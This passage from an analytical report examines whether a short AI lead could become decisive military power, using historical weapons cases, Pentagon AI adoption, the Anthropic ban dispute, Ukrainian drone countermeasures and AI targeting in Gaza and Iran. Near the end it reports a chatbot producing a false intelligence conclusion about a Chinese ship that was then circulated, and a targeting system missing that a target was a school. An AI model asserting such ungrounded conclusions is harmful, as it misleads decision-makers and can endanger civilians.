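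Britain's war against China is probably closer to what an AI leader might attempt. China was far larger and Britain never tried to rule it. But British steam warships could go up China's rivers and threaten its grain supply, which was enough to extract a treaty. Neither China nor any of the other losers had a weapon that could reach the winner's cities. They were also generations behind, or in the Aztecs' case thousands of years behind in metalworking. The comparison fits a country six to nine months behind in AI only if that lag produces a weapons gap as large as theirs.

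### The V-weapons

Germany began firing V-1s, small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosives, at London in June 1944. The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, followed in September. It was years ahead of anything the Allies had. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942. The Soviet copy did not do so until October 1948, even though its builders had captured V-2s and help from German engineers.

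The British adapted to the V-1 within weeks. In July they moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast and gave them better radar and shells that exploded automatically near a target. The guns shot down 17 per cent of the V-1s that came within reach in the first week, and 74 per cent in the last week of August. Nothing could stop a V-2 in flight. Double agents sent Germany false reports of where the weapons were landing to make it aim short, and Allied armies pushed the launchers back until London was out of range.

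But even without those measures, the V-2 would have made little difference. Germany launched about 3,000 of them, each carrying roughly a tonne of explosives, while British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs in a single raid on Dortmund in March 1945. The missile killed about 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died building it. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that the rocket programme was about as heavy a burden on Germany's economy as the Manhattan Project was on America's. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, Texas National Security Review, 2026) counts the V-weapons and the Me 262 jet among the wonder weapons that took resources away from proven arms and never made up for the loss.

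Hitler's government chose the V-weapons, which were too inaccurate and carried too little explosive for their price. A very capable AI might have pointed this out. The V-weapons are therefore good evidence that a technical lead can be worthless when the leading side picks the wrong weapon, but weaker evidence about a side that picks well. Missiles like the V-2 became far more important once they could carry nuclear warheads.

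### Four years as the only nuclear power

The atomic bomb is the best candidate for a new weapon that ended a war between major powers. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. By then its navy was gone and its cities were in ruins, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, so historians still disagree about how much the bomb contributed.

For the next four years no other country had nuclear weapons. The American stockpile was tiny at first, according to figures the US government later declassified:

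| End of year | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. The early bombs needed a trained team and about two days to assemble, and in mid-1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them.

Washington had a number of disputes with Moscow in those years, and it won some of them:

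| What Washington wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet troops out of northern Iran (1946) | They left in May, after diplomatic pressure and an oil deal that Iran's parliament later rejected |
| No Soviet bases at the Turkish Straits (1946) | Moscow stopped pressing for them |
| International control of atomic energy, on American terms (1946) | Moscow refused |
| Free elections in Eastern Europe | Communists took power across the region, last of all in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 |
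| Access to West Berlin (1948–1949) | Moscow blockaded the city for 11 months, then gave up after a huge airlift |
| A Soviet Union without the bomb | It tested one on 29 August 1949 |

It is hard to say what part the bomb played in the successes. President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin might have taken more risks in Berlin or Turkey if the United States had had no nuclear weapons. Still, the American nuclear monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Poland.

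Production explains much of this. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers, led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon, assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe and the Middle East. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly by the time it had enough bombs to change that assessment.

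Washington also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. An AI leader could make the same mistake about a rival's secret project, and might wait for a stronger position that it never reaches.

Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. By pimpale's definition, which requires political will as well as ability, it never had a decisive strategic advantage.

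The American nuclear monopoly would have been more useful if the United States had been able to produce thousands of bombs in the first year. AI software doesn't have this production delay, but a missile shield or a fleet of submarine-hunting drones would take years to build, as the bombs did.

### What won the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* gives the losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He thinks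 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the best published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high. But Biddle argues that the technology could produce such a result only because the Iraqis fought so badly and the coalition fought so well.

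Part of the argument is that the usual explanations don't fit what happened. The air campaign did not wipe out the Iraqi army before the ground war. About 2,000 tanks survived it, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back, which is more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Nor did the newest tanks make the difference everywhere. The US Marines mainly used M60A1s from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, the home team fights as if it had the same Soviet-designed T-72 tanks as the Iraqis and nearly always beats American units that have the modern M1A1. (The home team fights on the same ground again and again, so this comparison flatters it.)

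Iraq's elite Republican Guard made mistakes that Western armies train their soldiers to avoid. Its troops piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim, and shells went through the sand and the tank behind it. Outposts failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. After weeks of bombing, many tank crews took the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

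Biddle used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting to see how much these mistakes mattered. In the real battle, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The simulations varied two of the Iraqi mistakes, two of the American technologies and the quality of the American advance.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology and skill | American vehicles lost |
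|---|---|---|
| Poor digging and no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor digging only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Poor digging and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor digging only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor digging and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
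| Poor digging and no warning | Full technology, but a straggling advance | More than 25 |

One serious mistake was enough to ruin the defence when the attacker had the full set of American technology. A defender who made neither mistake destroyed more than 70 per cent of the attacking force and lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. This is because a thermal sight can pick out a tank on the surface through a sandstorm but can't see one below ground level, so the shooting starts at a range where both sides can see each other.

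The table also supports Aschenbrenner more than Biddle's conclusions might suggest. Without the two technologies, the Americans lost 40 vehicles even against an enemy that made both mistakes, so the technology was about as important as the errors. All these runs simulate one battle in flat desert, and the American regiment was only a scouting force with much heavier divisions behind it. Biddle claims that a competent Iraqi army would have inflicted losses at least as heavy as people had feared before the war, not that it would have won.

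Biddle also suggests that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled forces but changes little between equally skilled ones. AI could make both forces more skilled. The leader's AI might train troops, plan operations and spot the enemy's mistakes faster than any human staff. But the defender needs much less help. Even a modest AI adviser could tell a commander to dig tanks in below ground level and to treat silence from an outpost as a warning. A country six to nine months behind would have such an adviser, so the Iraq of 1991 is a poor analogy for China.

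Other countries studied the war closely but did not always draw lessons about training from it. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) says that Chinese military documents mostly emphasised getting the different services to fight together and neglected the role of skill. In the United States, confidence in air power kept growing. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that this confidence lasted through the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, although local ground forces had also been fighting there.

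China then spent three decades developing weapons to keep American ships and aircraft far from its coast, including precision missiles of its own. So the American lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in 1991 did not become a permanent lead over China, a richer country that had watched the war and had time to respond.

### Why some armies adopt new weapons quickly

The inventor of a weapon is not always the first to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Organisations change more easily if they spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are fairly young. Older ones have accumulated more people who can veto a reform.

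Horowitz's cases include aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, early 20th-century battle fleets and suicide bombing. Nuclear weapons were very expensive, but a country that could afford them did not have to reorganise its whole army. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while many newer groups did.

Carriers were expensive and required navies to change a lot. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but Japan used a fleet of them to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Japan and the United States fought the great carrier battles. Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, credits the American victory to better ways of organising and using carriers, since both navies had advanced ships and aircraft. That seems to give American planners too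 much credit, because Japan grouped six carriers into a single striking force before the United States did anything similar, and American shipyards then completed 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended.

Advanced AI is expensive to develop, which favours rich countries, but using it well may require armed forces to give up ranks, units and habits they have had for generations. The most powerful armed forces may find that hardest, according to Horowitz's theory.

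### Why copying has become harder

Countries once caught up quickly with a rival's new weapons. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* made every other battleship obsolete in 1906, and Germany had its own ships of that type in service by 1909. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, contrasts this with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 still had inferior stealth and engines, despite years of Chinese spying on American aircraft programmes.

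They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while a modern one has around 300,000. An F-4 of the late 1950s had about 1,000 lines of software code, compared with 1.7 million in an F-22. With so many parts, a small flaw in one can ruin the performance of others, and the engineers who know how to prevent this have usually learned it through years of failed tests. Spies can't steal much of that knowledge because it never appears in a blueprint.

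This finding weakens many objections to the strong claim, because they assume that rivals will soon copy whatever the leader builds. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a rival could steal the complete design of an AI-invented interceptor and still need a decade to make one that works.

Complexity helps the leader only up to a point. It also slows the leader down, and the F-22 took about 25 years to go from the first Air Force requirement to service. An AI that could do the leader's engineering might also give a follower some of the know-how that no blueprint contains. A rival doesn't need to copy a weapon if a decoy or a jammer is enough to counter it. China has now built more J-20s than the 187 operational F-22s that the United States bought before ending production.

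Their argument applies to aircraft, submarines and satellites much more than to AI models, which a thief can copy whole.

### Electricity as a precedent for AI

Most research on military innovation concerns particular weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI has more in common with electricity or the steam engine than with any one weapon. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, have uses nearly everywhere and depend on complementary inventions. For example, replacing a factory's central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came later, when owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

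The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. No single electrical weapon was decisive, but military uses appeared in one area after another, including searchlights for fortresses, radio for coordinating fleets, motors for submarines and electrical systems for aiming guns. These uses mattered in the First World War and became more important between the wars. Electricity also made industry more productive, which let countries make more weapons of every kind.

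Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during the war with Japan. But Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and they argue that its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity. They also compare the two countries' submarines to check whether Russia struggled with electricity in particular or with new naval technology in general.

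On this theory, an AI lead would bring broad and lasting advantages, but slowly, and mainly to countries with plenty of AI engineers, companies and infrastructure. That is good news for the United States in the long run, but the theory doesn't fit the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The process that began with the dynamo took 43 years to reach the First World War. At ten times the speed, it would still take more than four years, about six times the upper estimate of the current American lead.

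Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Ding and Dafoe's work to argue that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. The comparison with electricity has an obvious weakness. People had to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that matched skilled engineers could do some of that kind of work itself.

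### American optimism about new weapons

Governments and companies have often expected far too much of a new weapon. Lin collects American examples:

- The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. The barrels wore out too fast and ships could not supply enough power, and the Navy cancelled it in 2021.
- In 1961 an Army research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence. The United States opened one missile defence site in 1975 and closed it within months, because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.
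- A secretary of the Air Force thought the Airborne Laser, a missile-killing laser on a Boeing 747, might belong with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The aircraft went into storage in 2011.
- Russia has used hypersonic missiles against Ukraine, which has shot down many of them. The rest have done about as much damage as ordinary ballistic missiles.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes such mistakes partly to how people think and partly to their interests. Planners focus on the best case and ignore how long similar projects took. A programme manager who is candid about problems may lose funding to another programme. American officers also learn a "can-do" attitude that is useful in battle but encourages them to dismiss engineering limits.

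The mistake most relevant to AI is what Lin calls the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that an enemy will have no answer to one's new weapon. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that could each send several nuclear warheads to different targets. American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union would need a generation to make warheads small enough, but it was deploying its own version within about five years, on bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each country could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

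Lin also warns against the opposite error. People tend to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a pattern known as Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not established that they needed it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the Gulf War. The American military now worries that it depends too much on GPS.

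We can't estimate how often new weapons disappoint from a list of disappointments alone, because we also need to know how many similar promises came true. Guided bombs and stealth aircraft had enthusiastic promoters too, and they worked. Lin treats AI separately from lasers and rail guns, since engineers can change software without rebuilding a factory, and thinks people should judge each use of AI on its own record.

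### From victory to control

Weisiger cites Iraq and Afghanistan as wars that did not produce the governments Washington wanted. Both began with quick victories. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 American troops had died by the time President Bush announced the end of major combat, and more than 4,000 died in the years of insurgency and civil war that followed. In Afghanistan the Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001 and took it back in August 2021.

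Controlling a country requires people in it. A difficult occupation needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, according to a rule of thumb from RAND researcher James Quinlivan's work in the 1990s. For Iraq's 25 million people that meant 500,000, roughly three times as many as the coalition usually had there. For China's 1.4 billion it would mean 28 million.

Robots could change that arithmetic. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator with superintelligence could police a population with millions of perfectly obedient robots and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent. He is describing how a ruler could keep power at home, but a foreign occupier could use the same tools once it had built them and brought them in. Such an occupier would also lose no soldiers, which would help because casualties did much to turn American voters against both wars.

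Total defeat has also produced lasting control without robots. After 1945 the Allies rewrote the political systems of Germany and Japan. They had destroyed both countries' armed forces and sent large occupation armies, and in Japan they governed through the existing emperor and civil service. American leaders were never willing to commit as much to Afghanistan, so the failure there partly reflects how little they thought the country was worth. They would probably try harder against a rival that could build superintelligence.

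The aftermath of the Gulf War may be a better guide to what an AI leader would want. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power but made Iraq accept international inspections of its most dangerous weapons programmes. The inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme, and American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not revived it. A beaten government can therefore give up a weapons programme without an occupation. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, the arrangement depended on sanctions and air patrols, and the United States eventually invaded because it didn't believe the arrangement had worked. Checking that a defeated rival had stopped AI research might be harder still, since computers are easier to hide than uranium plants.

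### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

In *How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?*, the historian Michael Howard cautioned soldiers against looking to history for "lessons". He thought historians could at most raise questions and give warnings.

The small number of relevant cases is one reason for caution. If someone examined ten major inventions and found that none had decided a war between major powers, that would be weak evidence that the next one won't. Even if each invention had a 26 per cent chance of being decisive, there would be a one-in-20 chance of finding none in ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The count may also not be zero, since the atomic bomb may have decided the war with Japan in 1945. Even Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who doubted that technology by itself had ever decided battles, may have made an exception for the hydrogen bomb, according to The Dupuy Institute's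 *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018).

People also choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Aschenbrenner picks the Gulf War and Hendrycks and colleagues pick the conquistadors, while a sceptic picks the V-2. A fairer test would look at what happened after every case in which a state gained a large lead, including those where the weaker side gave in without a war. Hariri and Wingender's data on who adopted which arms since 1816 could help with part of this, but it doesn't record what governments conceded under threat.

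Decisive leads between major powers have also been rare because these powers traded, spied and hired each other's engineers, which usually kept them close together in technology. The large gaps were between Europeans and peoples who had little access to European industry. This helps the proponents, because it means the record is evidence that big leads over a major power have been rare, but much less evidence of what such a lead would do. If AI could open a gap of 50 years between the United States and China, Omdurman might be a better precedent than the V-2.

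Electric light, instruments and computers all made researchers more productive, so the proponents' strongest reply, that no past invention sped up invention itself, is false if taken literally. But none of these inventions could do a researcher's job. If an AI could, past growth in research would be a poor guide to future growth.

Faster invention would not by itself shorten the time armies need to learn to use new weapons. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, but an army trained and organised around them did not show what they could do until 1940, in France. *Situational Awareness* imagines going from horses and trenches to modern tank armies in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. A human army on that schedule would receive each new generation of weapons long before it had learned to use the last. It could keep up only if AI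 also took over much of the training, maintenance and command, or if the weapons needed no crews.

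## Armed forces using AI now: adoption and enemy countermeasures

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an urgent programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025 to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline only hundreds were in service, according to a Congressional Research Service review reported by WTMA (2025), a South Carolina radio station.

Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, summarises the reasons the Wall Street Journal found. Some drones were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and others existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. Better AI might have solved the software problem, but the Pentagon would still have needed to pick drones that a factory could make.

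### What American forces have received

Deliveries grew in 2026. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, received more than 25,000 systems for about $782 million, according to a government statement in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were defences against enemy drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones. The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition, as Harper reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Ukraine made nearly two million drones in 2024, or about 60,000 every 11 days.

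Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, its planners were still setting deadlines to firm up the proposal (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

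Larger weapons take much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes this year and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, according to Army Times (2026). GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that leadership and organisational problems were holding back the Navy's drones, which fits Horowitz's theory that established forces find reorganising hard. The Army has also had trouble with headsets that display information in front of a soldier's eyes. It received nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, but GAO says they don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

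The Pentagon is trying to buy weapons faster, but Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes GAO's warning that new weapons may reach troops before the Pentagon's independent testing office can find their faults.

Armed forces can get new general-purpose AI models much sooner than new weapons. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But access to a model doesn't guarantee that they can make good use of it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official says that work done in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude, would take four hours on government systems. The government's version could not read the official's email or build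 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference is larger than most plausible differences between the best American and Chinese models on office work.

### Seven months to remove one supplier

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how slowly an order about AI can take effect. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth responded by banning its products. Breaking Defense obtained the memos that followed and reported on them in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reported the partial reversal of the ban.

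| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban and gives the department six months |
| 6 March | A memo orders removal within 180 days |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September |
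| By mid-August | The Air Force tells contractors to "stand by", because they need not remove anything for now |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California overturns the ban |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation under a different law |

The Pentagon allowed seven months to remove one company's software, about as long as the American lead over China in AI. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into an order less than a page long. Its laboratory sent the July notice seven weeks after that, though it had told some contractors earlier.

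Dropping Anthropic was harder for contractors than the memos implied, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that a program depends on Anthropic. A government contracts lawyer made a similar point in March, when the Pentagon first allowed exemptions (The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). The military's own systems switched faster. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and Maven, the system that helps American officers find targets, had moved months earlier.

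The courts disagreed about the ban. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) quotes the California judge as calling it "illegal and baseless". The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

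A country's lead in AI therefore does not automatically pass to its army. American companies own the best models, and the government can lose access to one in a contract dispute. It can also make exceptions for a model it badly wants. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in American and foreign networks, and one former official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

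### What outsiders can see of China

China doesn't publish audits like GAO's, so outsiders have to rely on contracts, technical journals and military parades. The best evidence of scale is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a Georgetown University study that counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The count shows broad demand, but a contract may lead to a working system or to equipment that goes unused.

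Chinese forces are also interested in language models. In October 2025, Reuters described purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported a claim by researchers in Xi'an that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of the system's assessments.

The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) found that Chinese technical journals closely cover American work on generative AI and drone swarms. Chinese experts want similar capabilities but also worry that military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify an arms race.

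China can order a company to cooperate more easily than the United States can, and its factories already make most of the world's small drones. But its armed forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, and its government has removed many senior commanders in corruption investigations. It isn't known whether China gets new AI models into useful military service faster than the United States does.

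### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have had to adapt much faster. The small drones in their war are the best-documented modern case of a new weapon facing one countermeasure after another.

The basic weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and a camera. Its pilot wears video goggles and steers it into the target by radio. FPV drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and both armies were using them widely in 2023.

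A jammer defeats a radio-controlled drone by drowning out its signals. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, and Russian electronic warfare was an important reason. By early 2024, soldiers on both sides had small jammers in trenches and on vehicles. Pilots switched to frequencies the jammers didn't cover, and the other side adjusted its jammers within weeks or a few months.

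Jamming made drones much less efficient, but not useless. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. The rate depended on the place and the pilot's skill. Small drones still accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, because Ukraine launched so many.

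Some expensive Western weapons did worse. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, at first hit about 70 per cent of its targets in Ukraine, and that six weeks later it hit only 6 per cent because the Russians had adapted their jamming.

Russia then found a way around jamming that used no advanced AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the video and commands travel through the cable instead of by radio. Ukrainian specialists examined early Russian examples in the spring of 2024. By the following winter, Russian units were using them heavily against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and in March 2025 those troops had to give up most of the territory they held there. Russian and North Korean infantry also attacked in large numbers, so the drones were not the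 only cause of the retreat.

Ukraine had few fibre-optic drones of its own until 2025. It was fighting for survival, had captured examples to copy and needed no new science, but still took most of a year to field the drones in quantity. It had to find manufacturers, buy large amounts of cable and retrain pilots to fly without snagging it.

The other way to beat a jammer is to have the drone steer itself at the end of its flight. The pilot picks a target while the radio still works, and software on the drone then tracks it by camera and steers the rest of the way. According to Kateryna Bondar of CSIS in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), this raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, 100 drones would make 75 successful attacks instead of 15, so an enemy with ordinary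 drones would need five times as many to match them.

This is the clearest published case of AI improving battlefield results as well as speed. The software was much simpler than a frontier model and small enough to run on a cheap chip, and a human still chose the target. Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, around 0.5 per cent of its total, which was too few for a fivefold improvement to change the course of the war.

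Both sides have also used physical barriers, which work no matter how the enemy controls its drones. In early 2025 Russian troops hung nets over a road near Bakhmut, and Ukraine soon covered many of its own supply roads. Pilots look for gaps in the nets or use one drone to tear a hole for the next. Tearing holes uses up extra drones, while nets are cheap to repair.

Long-range drone attacks also went through a cycle of adaptation and countermeasures. According to the Financial Times, about 5 per cent of Russia's long-range attack drones got through Ukrainian defences in the first quarter of 2025 and 15 per cent in the second. Russia was launching more of them and flying them higher, out of reach of the machine guns that had been shooting many of them down. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which chase the attackers and ram them or explode nearby.

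An interceptor drone costs about $2,500, and the Russian drone it targets costs perhaps $35,000. Even if only one interceptor in three succeeded, Ukraine would spend about $7,500 per kill, a cost-exchange ratio of roughly 0.2. With Patriot missiles at about $4 million each, the ratio would be above 100. Russia has responded by adding rear-facing cameras, which help drones evade pursuers, and by introducing faster jet-powered models.

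| Measure | When | Main answer | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | Wide use in 2023 | Small jammers | Less than a year at full strength |
| A new radio frequency | Repeatedly since 2023 | Adjusted jammers | Weeks to a few months |
| Excalibur shells | Early in the war | GPS jamming | Six weeks |
| Fibre-optic drones | Early examples in spring 2024, heavy use by winter | Nets, shotguns, attacks on pilots, Ukrainian copies | Most of a year |
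| Software for the final approach | Small numbers in 2024 | Nets, smoke and camouflage | Jammers still can't stop it |
| High-flying long-range drones | Spring 2025 | Interceptor drones | Several months |

On these figures, a lead of six to nine months would last much longer than most single advantages do. If the leader released improvements one at a time, each would fade. But it could save up several and use them together in one offensive, before the enemy had countered any of them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has been able to do that, partly because both buy many of the same Chinese components and neither has been far ahead in technology.

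### AI that picks targets

In Gaza, Israel used AI to choose people and buildings to attack. The former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the armed forces had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

The fullest account of AI use in the Gaza war that began in 2023 is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A sample check had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system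 a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza faster, but it did not win quickly. It killed most of Hamas's senior leaders and destroyed much of Gaza, yet Hamas could still govern part of the territory at the ceasefire of October 2025. Having more targets did not help Israel work out how to replace Hamas. AI's contribution to the war is hard to separate from that of bombs, troops and looser rules on civilian deaths.

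The American system, Maven, combines images and other intelligence and suggests what to strike. A 2024 Georgetown University study found that a US Army unit using it could do with about 20 people what had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven's software recognised a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are surely better, though the Pentagon hasn't published comparable results for them.

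American officers used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote about nuclear command, told the newspaper that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

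An army could check every target thoroughly and still keep most of the time that AI saves, if it had trained enough people to do the checking. One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 100 in 33 minutes. Spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours, or a day's work for six or seven people.

An enemy can also benefit from American AI. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to collect information on US naval forces. The user had built software to track ships from public data and asked about weaknesses in the ships' communications equipment.

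### The false report about a Chinese ship

Schuler mainly discusses an incident in the spring of 2026 that CNN revealed on 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

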